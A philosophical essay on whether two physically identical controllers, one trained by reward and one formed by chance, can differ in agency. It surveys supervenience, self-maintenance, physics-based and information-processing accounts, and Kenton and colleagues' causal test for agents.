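# Can two physically identical systems differ in agency?

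## What it means for two systems to be physically identical

Agency is, roughly, the capacity to act to steer what happens towards a goal. People have it and rocks do not, but cases such as bacteria, thermostats and chess programs are disputed. Whether two physically identical systems can differ in agency depends on what determines agency. A perfect copy of an agent is also an agent if agency depends only on the present arrangement of a system's parts, but it might not be if agency also depends on the system's surroundings or past.

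For example, suppose a cart starts in the middle cell of a three-cell corridor with a charging point at one end. A lamp indicates which end, on for right and off for left. A chip on the cart reads the lamp and steers. Its policy, the rule by which inputs determine outputs, is to go right when the lamp is on and left when it is off. Engineers trained this chip, which at first steered at random. Whenever the cart reached the charging point, they sent the chip a reward signal that strengthened whatever settings had led there. They then froze the settings permanently.

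Now suppose that somewhere else, with no engineers and no reward, loose atoms happen to settle into exactly the same arrangement. Someone finds the result and bolts it to a matching cart in a matching corridor. The odds against this are absurd, but no law of nature rules it out. (Donald Davidson's Swampman, the replica of a man that a lightning strike makes by accident, is the famous case of this kind.)

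The twin controllers, the trained chip and the chance chip, have the same microstate, which is the complete physical description of a system at one moment, down to its smallest parts. They also obey the same laws, so with the same lamp in front of them they steer the same way, or have the same odds of steering each way if the laws involve chance. Inspecting their insides would not distinguish them either, because every trace that training left in the trained chip also exists, by luck, in the chance chip. Yet it is tempting to say that only the trained chip turns right *in order to* reach the charging point, which raises the question of whether one of them could be an agent and the other not.

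*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as "a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal", which is the definition used here. It gives four conditions, largely following a 2009 proposal by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. The system must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own action, have goals or norms that regulate its dealings with the environment, and adapt its actions in light of those goals. The twins meet the first two conditions reasonably well. Their goal is harder to identify, because nothing in their two-line rule refers to a charging point. Whether the chip adapts is also unclear, because its output changes with the lamp but its rule never changes, and Abel and colleagues point out that a fixed policy can be counted as adaptive or not.

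Other accounts of agency require more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception, which explains action in terms of intention, and a standard theory, on which the agent's mental states and events cause the action. Some philosophers argue, however, that beings incapable of intentional action can still be agents. A reader who thinks two such chips are far too simple to be agents can imagine a much larger identical pair instead. The puzzle arises because the chips are identical, so making them more complex would not remove it.

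We don't need a finished theory of agents to compare duplicates. *What is an agent in reductionist materialism?*, a question posted on the online forum LessWrong, accepts that a rock can be broken down into smaller and smaller physical parts, but finds no justification for how one would construct an agent out of quarks. Even without knowing how to build an agent, we can ask the more modest question of what two systems must have in common to guarantee that they match in agency.

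### Supervenience, local and global

The standard tool here is supervenience. A-properties supervene on B-properties when things cannot differ in their A-properties without also differing in their B-properties. List (2023), in *The first-personal argument against physicalism*, borrows an example from David Lewis in which a printer puts dots on a page that form a triangle. The triangle's shape supervenes on the dots because nobody could turn it into a circle while leaving every dot where it was.

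Two physically identical things can still differ in many properties. In *Supervenience* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005), Brian McLaughlin and Karen Bennett imagine a forger whose copy of an El Greco matches the original molecule for molecule. The copy has the same size and pattern of colours, but it is still a forgery and would sell for much less at auction. Size and pattern are intrinsic properties, which depend only on the thing itself, while being an El Greco is a relational property, which also depends on the thing's past or surroundings.

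Supervenience comes in a local version, which compares individual things, and a global version, which compares whole worlds. Jaegwon Kim gave the strong form of the local version in the 1980s. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and two things are B-indiscernible when they agree in every B-property. A strongly supervenes on B when, for any things x and y in any possible worlds w₁ and w₂,

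if x in w₁ is B-indiscernible from y in w₂, then x in w₁ is A-indiscernible from y in w₂.

Kim also wrote a version with the operator □, "necessarily":

□∀x ∀F∈A [ Fx → ∃G∈B ( Gx ∧ □∀y ( Gy → Fy ) ) ]

In words, this means that, necessarily, anything with an A-property F has some B-property G such that, necessarily, everything with G has F. This is a little stronger than the version with worlds, because it requires a particular B-property that guarantees F, while the other version only rules out a difference in A-properties without a difference in B-properties. The difference between the versions doesn't matter for agency. If F is the property of being an agent and B contains all intrinsic physical properties, then G can be the property of having exactly this microstate.

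If agency supervenes locally on the physical, either both twins are agents or neither is, so a single pair of duplicates that differ in agency would refute local supervenience. If the twins differed, they would refute even Kim's weak form, which requires indiscernible things to match only when they are in the same world, because the two chips are in the same world.

When two things cannot differ in one respect without differing in another, the reason is sometimes a law of nature. The Wiedemann-Franz law ties a metal's electrical conductivity to its thermal conductivity, so two metals cannot differ in one without differing in the other, but presumably they could under other laws. The triangle's dependence on its dots is stricter, because it would hold under any laws. Philosophers call this stricter kind of necessity metaphysical.

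Global supervenience is weaker than local supervenience. It requires only that two worlds with exactly the same world-wide pattern of B-properties also have the same world-wide pattern of A-properties. As Bennett explains in her 2025 entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the shapes on a dollar bill supervene locally on the arrangement of the ink, but its being a dollar does not. That depends on who printed it and where, so even a perfect counterfeit is not a dollar. But if the whole world were copied, including its printing presses and treasury, the copy of a genuine bill would also be genuine.

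If "same pattern" meant only that physically identical worlds must contain the same number of agents, the trained chip could be the agent in this world and a tea towel the agent in a physical duplicate of it. McLaughlin and Bennett therefore use strong global supervenience when they discuss physicalism. It requires that every one-to-one pairing of two worlds' inhabitants that preserves the B-properties (here, physical properties) also preserves the A-properties (here, agency).

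Local supervenience implies global supervenience, but the converse fails, as an example adapted from Cranston Paull and Theodore Sider shows. Let P be the twins' microstate and Q the property of being a training workshop, and say that a chip is M when it has P and something in its world has Q. Suppose two chips both have P and lack Q, but the first is in a world that contains a workshop and the second is alone in its world. Only the first chip is M, so M does not supervene locally on P and Q. M does supervene globally on them, because any two worlds with the same distribution of P and Q must also have the same distribution of M.

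The trick works because M is relational while P and Q are intrinsic. For intrinsic properties, local and global supervenience are equivalent, as Oron Shagrir and Bennett have both argued. Paull and Sider plausibly assume that any object could have an intrinsic duplicate that exists alone. If agency is intrinsic, and the trained chip has it but the chance chip lacks it, then a world containing only a duplicate of the trained chip contains an agent, while a world containing only a duplicate of the chance chip does not. These two worlds are physically identical, so global supervenience fails as well. Anyone who accepts global supervenience must therefore treat the twins alike or hold that agency is relational.

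### Reduction, identity and multiple realisability

It would be easy to slide from "agency supervenes on the physical" to "agency is just something physical". These are different claims.

Identity is the most demanding. It would make being an agent the same property as some physical property, just as being water is being H₂O. (The two chips are "physically identical" only in the sense of being exactly alike.) Reductionism about agency is the view that facts about agents are nothing over and above physical facts, however complicated. Some philosophers think this requires identity of properties, while others think a weaker relation is enough, and Peter van Inwagen has complained that people who use the phrase "nothing over and above" never explain it. On any reasonable reading, though, reduction requires supervenience.

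Supervenience does not entail reduction, because it is only a pattern of covariation and can hold for trivial reasons. In Bennett's example, 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt, because the sum cannot vary at all and so cannot vary without the T-shirt varying. The radius and area of a circle supervene on each other, but they cannot each be what makes the other so. Even if agency supervened on the microstate, that fact would still need an explanation.

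Many philosophers want supervenience without reduction partly because of multiple realisability. A physical property realises a higher-level property when it plays the causal role that goes with the higher-level property, which is multiply realisable when physically different things can play that role. A box of copper relays could carry out the twins' two-line policy, and so could a child with a written instruction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* gives parallel cases in which things differ in their neurons without differing mentally, in their circuitry without differing computationally, or in their molecules without differing in temperature. If chips, relays and children can all be agents, no single physical arrangement looks like a good candidate for what agency is.

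Multiple realisability allows different physical bases to yield the same higher-level property, but it doesn't support the claim that physically identical twins can differ in agency. For the twins to differ, the same physical base would have to yield different higher-level properties, which local supervenience forbids. A philosopher can therefore hold both that agents take many physical forms and that a perfect physical copy of any agent is also an agent.

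### Five grades of sameness

"Physically identical" can cover more or less of the world. Each row below adds something to the row above it.

| What the two systems share | What can still differ | Do the twins qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Microstate | Laws, surroundings, past, the rest of the world | Yes |
| Microstate and laws | Surroundings, past, the rest of the world | Yes |
| The same surroundings as well | Past, distant and future events | Yes, in matching corridors |
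| The same past as well | Distant and future events | No |
| Identical whole worlds | Nothing physical | No |

Laws get their own row because the arrangement of atoms alone doesn't determine what a system does. The chip steers the cart because of how charges move through silicon. If the laws were different, the lamp might no longer affect the cart, even with every atom in the same place. Sydney Shoemaker and others deny that the laws could vary in this way. They hold that a property's role in the laws is essential to it, so nothing could have a charge without behaving as charges do. On their view, the microstate already fixes many of the laws. "Physical duplicates" will mean systems that share both microstate and laws, so the twins are duplicates on either view.

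The past is the trickiest row, because a thing's past usually leaves marks on it, and those marks are part of its present state. In *The micro and the social*, a 2025 essay, the philosopher Daniel Little argues that history can make a difference where the microscopic parts do not, but the parts differ in two of his examples. The first compares two vessels of water at the same temperature, one boiling hard because it was heated quickly and the other still because it was heated slowly. The molecules in the two vessels have different positions and motions right now. The second compares magnetic and non-magnetic bars of iron, whose atoms, as he says himself, line up differently. In both cases, history makes a difference through the present microstate. That can't happen with the twins, because the chance chip has every physical feature that training gave the trained chip. If their pasts make a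 difference to their agency, they do so without leaving any difference in the chips.

Two chips with the same surroundings and the same past could still differ in their relations to distant or future things. Some relational properties depend on such things. Whether a ticket is a winning one, for example, may depend on a draw next week in another city, though it is hard to see why agency should depend on anything so remote. Only the bottom row excludes all such differences, because it compares a chip with its counterpart in a duplicate world, which has its own trained chip, its own chance chip, and a copy of everything else.

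### What a physicalist has to accept

Physicalism is the view that the physical facts settle all the others. It commits physicalists only to a claim about whole worlds, so they need not say that physical duplicates within a world match in every respect, or give the twins the same verdict. In Frank Jackson's wording, any world that is a minimal physical duplicate of ours is a duplicate in every respect. A minimal duplicate copies the physical facts and adds nothing else, so a physicalist can still grant that other worlds might contain ghosts. The claim must hold with metaphysical necessity, because a dualist can also accept laws of nature that correlate mental states with physical states.

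McLaughlin and Bennett use beliefs to explain the choice of the global version. Many philosophers think that what a person believes depends partly on her environment. If so, two people with the same brain states can have different beliefs, and nobody should think that refutes physicalism.

The same reasoning covers the twins. If the trained chip is an agent and the chance chip is not, they differ because of the training, which consisted of reward signals, changes to the chip's settings and engineers at a bench. All of that was physical, so the difference in agency does come with a physical difference, though not one inside the chips. A counterexample to physicalism would need a second world with the same two chips, the same corridors, the same training and the same lucky accident, in which the trained chip was not an agent. A difference in agency between the twins would not show that agency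 is supernatural, just as a perfect counterfeit does not show that money is.

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the results of a 2020 survey of philosophers, the most recent listed by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. Of those who answered the question about physicalism and the mind, 51.9% accepted or leaned towards physicalism, 32.1% accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism, and 15.9% gave some other answer. In the same survey, 58.1% accepted or leaned towards externalism about mental content, the view that what a thought is about can depend on things outside the thinker's head. Only 23% of the 7,685 philosophers in the target group completed the survey, and Bourget and Chalmers discuss the selection bias this might introduce. The physicalism question was also only about minds, and someone could easily give a different answer about carts.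 List argues that physicalism is false because of consciousness, but is prepared to grant that beliefs, desires and preferences, the mental states closest to agency, supervene on the physical.

If the twins differed in agency, that would still refute every theory on which being an agent depends only on the chip's present physical make-up. McLaughlin has named this style of argument, in which one argues against a reduction by denying a supervenience claim that it implies. Part of its appeal is that it also works against theories nobody has yet written down. But it requires a convincing pair of duplicates, and someone who thinks that agency is entirely inside the chip will reply that both twins are agents or that neither is.

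## Agency as a matter of present internal organisation

Anyone who thinks that agency is entirely inside the chip has to explain what in the chip makes something an agent. Steering towards a charging point takes time, and at a single instant the cart isn't steering anywhere. So agency must depend on both the microstate and the laws that govern how it changes. The twins share both, so if agency depends on nothing else, they can't differ in agency.

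In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argue that agency in living things consists of processes that depend on each other as they unfold, and that a frozen snapshot of them is only "a picture of a dead organization". Biehl reaches a similar view in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018) by studying artificial universes such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. If we pick out the patterns at each time-step separately, we then have to match them up from one step to the next, and when two gliders collide it may be impossible to tell which of them, if either, came out. Biehl therefore treats an entity as a pattern spread over time as well as space, in which every part makes all the other parts more probable.

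A pattern spread over time can include the past, though, and the twins' pasts differ. Anyone who wants agency to depend on the present therefore has to keep the period short. If it begins once both chips exist and are on their carts, nothing in the process distinguishes the twins as long as their corridors match.

### Systems that keep themselves going

Barandiaran and colleagues begin by loosely describing an agent as a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to goals or norms. They draw three conditions from this description, which are stricter than the versions Abel and colleagues later adapted.

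One condition for agency is individuality, meaning that the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A living cell does this by building the membrane that separates it from the water outside. By contrast, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them.

The system must also be the source of its activity, and this turns out to be hard to state. We might say that the agent is whatever supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and still steers towards its target. Or we might look for statistical signs that changes in the system come before changes in the environment. But a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it differ physically only for a split second, and after that gravity and air resistance dominate both descents. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for a weaker idea, which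 they call modulation. Let S be the state of the system and E the state of the environment:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

The first two equations are symmetrical, because the system's and the environment's rates of change each depend on both the system and the environment. Q is the set of conditions under which the two interact, and p stands for conditions that the system can alter. The last equation applies only during some interval T. When the diver's muscles contract at the cliff edge (a change in S), the diver goes from standing on solid ground to free fall (a change in p). The environment does not typically change the conditions of the interaction in this way.

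The remaining condition is normativity. A planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature, but an agent can fail at what it is doing, so there must be some norm that it meets or misses, and the norm must be its own. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
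| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming up a food gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A bacterium has norms because it maintains itself. On the full definition, an agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down in isolation. The network needs certain things from its environment, and it adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help keep some of its own processes going. In a bacterium, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that the reactions need. Without food, these processes stop. Food is therefore good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it,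 whatever any observer thinks, and the bacterium can swim towards sugar well or badly.

This derivation does not depend on how the network arose. If atoms had fallen together by chance a second ago into a working bacterium, it would already need sugar and swim towards it. On this account it would be an agent, with goals as genuine as those of a bacterium with billions of years of ancestors. The network does not have to be alive either, since Barandiaran and colleagues allow that patterns of brain activity or habits might sustain themselves in a similar way. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still bases agency on self-maintaining systems far from equilibrium, which persist only while energy and matter flow through them.

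Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, doubts that survival can supply all of an agent's goals. An animal can have the goal of eating an insect or slightly lowering its temperature, and it won't die if it fails. Barandiaran and colleagues can partly answer this, because they allow norms to come in degrees and count an imbalance as a threat even if it would do serious damage only later. An animal that misses enough insects will starve. Goals that work against survival are harder to accommodate. Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn and then die, so the norm behind that journey would have to come from something other than the salmon's own survival.

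Fulda also objects that goals and causes support different explanations. If a bacterium swims left in order to reach sugar, it would have swum right had the sugar been on the right. That swimming left kept it alive doesn't imply this. I think the objection is right about self-maintenance alone, but the definition also requires the system to adjust to its environment. A system that adjusts must respond differently to at least some different conditions.

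The definition also makes agency depend on the system's surroundings, because it counts something as an agent for a particular coupling with a particular environment. The same bacterium might regulate its position in one liquid and merely drift in another. Physical duplicates therefore have to match in agency only when their surroundings are also relevantly alike, as the twins' corridors are.

### Agency in physics

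Two accounts from physics require much less for agency than a metabolism. Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, begins with a gas that heats up when something compresses it. A person may have pushed a piston, or wind may have pushed air down a mountainside. The difference doesn't affect how we describe the gas, and we can call either the person or the wind an agent because we are leaving out the physics that made it push. Rovelli concludes that describing something as an agent always means ignoring some of the physical links between it and the rest of the world.

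The kind of agent something is depends on what we ignore about it and why. A meteorite that hits the Moon is an external agent if we are studying the Moon's surface and don't care where the meteorite came from. A computer that controls a door is an internal agent because it has complex internal dynamics that we could reconstruct. A man deciding whether to open the door is an independent agent because his internal dynamics are too complex for us to reconstruct.

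Rovelli also gives a physical model of choosing. A warm system, the agent, is in weak and occasional contact with a colder world made of N parts. Now and then it passes some heat to one of the parts at random. This selects one alternative out of N and so produces log₂N bits of information, and Rovelli argues that a rise in entropy ΔS must pay for them:

log₂N < ΔS

For a choice between two alternatives, this becomes C ΔT ≫ k T_w, where C is the agent's heat capacity, ΔT the temperature difference, k Boltzmann's constant and T_w the temperature of the world. The agent's excess energy must be much larger than the world's thermal noise. This condition depends only on present quantities, not on training or a designer. But the warm system has no goal, so the model covers at most the choosing part of agency.

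Rovelli holds that two situations with different high-level descriptions cannot have identical microphysics. Two computers running different software must differ somewhere in their particles, and so must two people with different moral values, perhaps in their synapses. He asserts this without argument, and a "situation" could include a system's past and surroundings, in which case it wouldn't follow that physically identical systems match in agency. However, his examples all concern the inside of the system, and for software it is very plausible that any difference requires a physical difference inside the computer.

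Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, in *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023), reply that Rovelli's notion is too thin, because if every interacting system is an agent, there is no reason to distinguish agency from interaction. This objection is fair to Rovelli's external agents but less fair to his independent ones. They propose instead that an agent processes information, models its environment, and uses the model in later interactions. The model can be extremely simple, because sorting incoming data into categories is enough. More complex agents have feedback between their models, draw on a stored history, or simulate situations they have never met.

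Barzegar and colleagues set a very low threshold for agency. An elementary system without parts can't be an agent, because it has no structure to organise information with. But they accept, while admitting it is counterintuitive, that a single electron could in principle qualify if it sorted its interactions by position and spin. They also call their account perspectival, since an atom can qualify if we treat it as a composite of particles but not if we treat it as a single unit. The atom is physically the same either way, so even an account that requires certain internal structure may need a decision about which structure to count.

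### Three classes of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) set a higher bar for agency and try to make it measurable. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, they sort systems by how each one turns an input I into an output R, with ε as random noise.

Class I systems are reactive and have no memory:

R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)

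In systems of this kind, which include simple reflexes, the factor α may drift over time but never depends on the input. Someone who knows how the system works can therefore recover the input from the output, apart from the noise.

Class II systems transform their input in a way that nobody can reverse, and they can have internal states that carry a memory of past inputs. The transformation 𝒯 itself stays fixed:

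R(t) = 𝒯[I(t)] + ε(t)

In Class III, the transformation changes with the system's own activity:

R_t = 𝒯_t[I_t] + ε_t

𝒯_{t+1} = 𝒢(𝒯_t, R_t)

After each output, the rule 𝒢 produces a new transformation, which then handles the next input. Kagan and colleagues claim that only Class III systems can be agents. They present this condition as necessary but not sufficient. They don't require learning in the sense of improvement towards a reward or goal.

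Kagan and colleagues illustrate the last two classes with simulated memristors, electrical components whose resistance depends on the voltage or current they have received before. In an ordinary ideal memristor, this dependence follows a fixed law. The Class III version also adjusts its own sensitivity and baseline according to slow averages of its recent activity. When they fed both a regular wave and plotted output against input, the ordinary memristor kept tracing the same loop, while the adaptive one's loop gradually shifted. With a signal that sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, the ordinary memristor's gain settled to a constant, while the adaptive one's rose.

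This scheme classifies thermostats inconsistently. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, but these are the same device, since "bang-bang" is the engineering term for control that is either fully on or fully off.

The double listing happens because the classes combine two tests, one for memory and one for whether the input can be recovered from the output. A thermostat that turns the heating on whenever the room is below 20 degrees has no memory, which suggests Class I. But the heating is on at both 12 and 17 degrees, so the input can't be recovered, which suggests Class II. The equations favour Class II, since the output isn't a multiple of the temperature, and Kagan and colleagues list thresholding among the things 𝒯 can do. Many real thermostats also turn on at one temperature and off at a higher one. Between the two,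 the heating stays on or off as it was, which is a kind of memory and puts these thermostats in Class II by either test.

The worked example doesn't settle the matter, because a real thermostat has to respond to the temperature, while the gain in the simulated "thermostatic switch" switches between two values on a timer, regardless of the input.

Neither class permits agency, so the ordinary thermostat fails the condition whichever class we put it in. A thermostat that adjusts its own threshold raises a problem at the boundary that matters for agency. Kagan and colleagues say it is still only Class I, which is reasonable if a clock moves the threshold. But if the thermostat moves the threshold in response to its own recent output, it satisfies the equations for Class III.

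The distinction between a changed rule and a changed state is also unclear. The ordinary memristor's resistance varies with its internal state, yet Kagan and colleagues count its law as fixed. But the adaptive memristor's sensitivity and baseline also vary according to fixed equations. If we count those two quantities as part of the state, the whole device follows one unchanging law and falls into Class II. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that in their own equations, too, the modeller can often choose what to treat as a parameter and what to treat as a variable. Kagan and colleagues could reply that the adaptive quantities change much more slowly than the rest, but slowness is a matter of degree. This dependence on the modeller is awkward for them because they object to frame-dependent accounts on the ground that agency should be an objective feature of the system.

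### The lookup table

Kagan and colleagues insist on looking inside a system because its behaviour can mislead. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by finding each reply in a vast lookup table. He used the example to argue that behaviour alone can't settle whether something is intelligent.

In a smaller version for the corridor, one cart has a deterministic chip that, unlike the twins, keeps changing its rule as it goes. A list records which way this chip would steer after every possible sequence of up to 100 lamp signals, which takes 2¹⁰¹ − 2 entries, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. A second device stores the list, keeps track of the signals so far, and steers as the matching entry directs. For 100 runs, nobody watching the carts could tell the two devices apart.

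Internally, the adaptive chip rewrites its rule, while its behavioural copy only moves through a fixed list. Kagan and colleagues' scheme puts the chip in Class III and the copy in Class II, unless we count the copy's place in the list as its rule. So the chip could be an agent while the copy could not.

The table and the adaptive chip have different microstates, so they are not a counterexample to local supervenience. The table matches only the adaptive chip's behaviour, whereas the chance chip matches the trained chip atom for atom. One can therefore hold that behaviour isn't enough for agency and still have no reason to treat the chance chip and the trained chip differently.

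The table also exposes a weakness in the measurements. Kagan and colleagues test for adaptation by comparing inputs with outputs, so a large enough table of the adaptive memristor's responses would produce the same shifting loop and rising gain. Telling the two apart would require examining their internal workings.

### Verdicts on the twin controllers

These accounts disagree about whether the twins are agents, but each gives both twins the same answer.

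Neither chip is an agent on Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, because its parts don't produce or repair one another. Reaching the charging point keeps the cart running, but this isn't the feedback between behaviour and self-maintenance that the definition requires. A flat battery stops the chip but leaves its silicon in place, and recharging restarts it exactly as before. The engineers' reward doesn't make the trained chip an agent either, because Barandiaran and colleagues exclude systems that merely optimise a function fixed from outside. Fulda similarly says that a thermostat's goals derive from its design. The trained chip may have a derivative goal of this kind that the chance chip lacks, but on either view such a goal isn't enough for agency.

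For Rovelli, both chips are internal agents, like the computer that controls the door, because we could reconstruct how the lamp leads to the steering. Someone could describe one chip as an agent and trace the other's circuits in full, but they could just as well do it the other way round.

Barzegar and colleagues' definition makes both chips agents of the simplest kind, because each sorts the light into two categories and uses the result to steer. But they say an agent builds its model as well as using it. If the model is the current reading of the lamp, both chips build it afresh on every run. If it is the chip's settings, training produced them in one chip and chance in the other, so agency would depend on the chip's history. The first interpretation fits better with their view that simple categorisation is enough.

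Neither chip can be an agent under Kagan and colleagues' condition. If +1 stands for "lamp on" and "right", and −1 for "lamp off" and "left", the policy is R = I, which is the Class I equation with α = 1 and no noise. The trained chip may have been in Class III during training, because its rule changed in response to the results of its own steering, but freezing the settings ended that. If the engineers had left the learning circuit running, the chance chip would contain the same running circuit, so either both chips would meet the condition or neither would.

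## Agency as a matter of how a system would respond to change

Kagan and colleagues rule out the trained chip because its rule no longer changes. One could instead ask whether a system's rule would change if the world worked differently, even if the world never does.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. The definition starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent's outputs. For example, a firm sets its price to maximise profit, and it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The firm is therefore an agent under this definition. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

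### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

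P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

P(cheese | left) = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30

Changing the ice or the cheese changes which choice is better:

| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Right succeeds | Left succeeds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
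| 0.75 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

The advantage of going right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is positive when p and q are both above one half or both below it. If either is one half, the two choices are equally good.

On the original ice, a mouse that goes right to get cheese behaves exactly like a mouse that can only go right. We can tell them apart by making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the opposite way from the one it tries to go, and giving it enough runs to learn this. If the mouse is an agent, it will switch to trying to go left.

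### Treating rules as variables

Kenton and colleagues use structural causal models to turn this into a general test. Such a model has a set of variables and an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and random noise. An intervention replaces one of the equations, for example by setting a variable to a fixed value.

The mouse's choice D affects its position X, which affects whether it gets the cheese, U. These are object-level variables, which describe what happens in a single run. Kenton and colleagues pair each one with a mechanism variable, which describes how that object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism X̃ is the slipperiness of the ice, Ũ is the rule for where the cheese goes, and D̃ is the mouse's policy.

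Suppose the mouse plays many times and learns only from earlier runs. If we push it into the left-hand square during one run, we intervene on an object-level variable, and the mouse cannot adapt. If we make the floor more slippery in every run, we intervene on a mechanism. Once the mouse has finished learning, we can find its new policy by watching many more runs.

Researchers who build causal models usually assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one does not change the others. For instance, the law that relates air temperature to altitude is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Kenton and colleagues drop this assumption because they are looking for a policy that depends on the slipperiness of the ice.

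Their Algorithm 1 finds the causal arrows between the variables, including arrows between mechanisms:

1. Take two variables, W and V. Hold all the others fixed, vary W, and see whether the probabilities of V's values change. If they do, draw an arrow from W to V. Repeat this for every pair, in both directions.
2. Check that each object-level variable has an arrow from exactly one mechanism, and that no arrow goes from an object-level variable to a mechanism.
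3. For each arrow between two mechanisms, W̃ → Ṽ, make the variables that W directly affects stop responding to W. If Ṽ can still respond to W̃, mark the arrow as "terminal".
4. Now make the variables that V directly affects stop responding to V. If Ṽ can still respond to W̃, remove the mark.

For the mouse, step 1 produces two arrows between mechanisms, X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃, because the mouse changes its policy when the ice or the cheese changes.

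Step 3 separates what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants only as a means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so X̃ → D̃ is not terminal. Nothing in the model depends on U, so Ũ → D̃ is marked as terminal.

Step 4 removes responses that serve no purpose. If the mouse's choice no longer affected its position, the mouse would have no reason to change its policy when the cheese moved. The response would disappear, so the arrow keeps its mark.

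Algorithm 2 then uses the terminal arrows to find the agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow goes into its mechanism, and a utility, something an agent values for its own sake, if a terminal arrow comes out of it. D is therefore a decision and U a utility, while X is neither. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. A model with no arrows between mechanisms contains no agents.

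Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the right diagram under five assumptions. These include that agents always choose whatever maximises their expected utility, that they never switch between equally good policies for no reason, and that terminal arrows go only into the mechanisms of decisions. The last of these comes close to assuming that only agents adapt in the relevant way, which a critic of the definition would dispute. The proof therefore supports using the algorithms to find agents if the definition is correct, but it doesn't show that the definition is correct.

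The algorithms can also give the wrong number of agents. For example, Algorithm 2 merges a person and a robot assistant into a single agent if they have exactly the same utility.

### Testing the twins

To test the twin controllers, we can rewire both carts so that the command "right" drives them left. Each chip still sends the command "right" when the lamp is on, no matter how many runs we allow, and each cart goes to the wrong end every time. The chips' rule doesn't respond to this or any other change in the effects of steering, so neither chip is an agent.

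If agency depends on how a system would respond to change, two physically identical systems cannot differ in agency, because they would respond alike to the same changes. Such a definition is therefore compatible with local supervenience, as long as we put both systems through the same changes.

The definition also doesn't require a system to have adapted before. If both chips had a running learning circuit, the chance chip would adapt to a rewired cart as readily as the trained chip, even though it had never learned before. Both would then be agents under the definition.

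Kenton and colleagues' definition also doesn't depend on how a system produces its responses. Suppose a lookup table were copied from a chip that learns, and covered successes as well as lamp signals. The table would adapt to a rewired cart just as the chip would, until its list ran out. Kenton and colleagues' definition gives no reason to treat the two differently, but Kagan and colleagues' scheme does.

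### Does the creation process count?

Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat is not an agent on its own, because it would carry on as before if someone altered its heater to cool the room. But its designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the altered heater, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training by reward that produced the trained chip, they consider the training process an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

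For the twins, this gives the following verdicts:

| System tested | Trained chip | Chance chip |
|---|---|---|
| The chip alone | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| The chip with its creation process | Agent | Not an agent |

If the engineers had trained their chip on a cart with reversed steering, the rewards would have strengthened the opposite rule. The loose atoms that formed the chance chip would have settled the same way even if its future cart's steering had been reversed.

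The chips differ only in what would have happened if the corridor or cart had been different in the past. The trained chip is no easier to retrain. If someone unfroze both chips today and trained them on rewired carts, the same rewards would change both in the same way.

Kenton and colleagues say that when the aim is to detect goal-directed behaviour, the relevant notion of agency often includes the process that creates the system. They also say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from that process. They acknowledge that having to consider it may seem inconvenient, and they don't give a rule for when to include it.

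Even if we include it, the two chips don't differ in agency. The system that counts as an agent in the bottom row of the table is larger than the chip and contains engineers and reward signals as well. Its counterpart contains drifting atoms and a chip, so the two larger systems are physically very different. Being part of an agent doesn't make the trained chip an agent, just as being part of a person doesn't make a hand a person.

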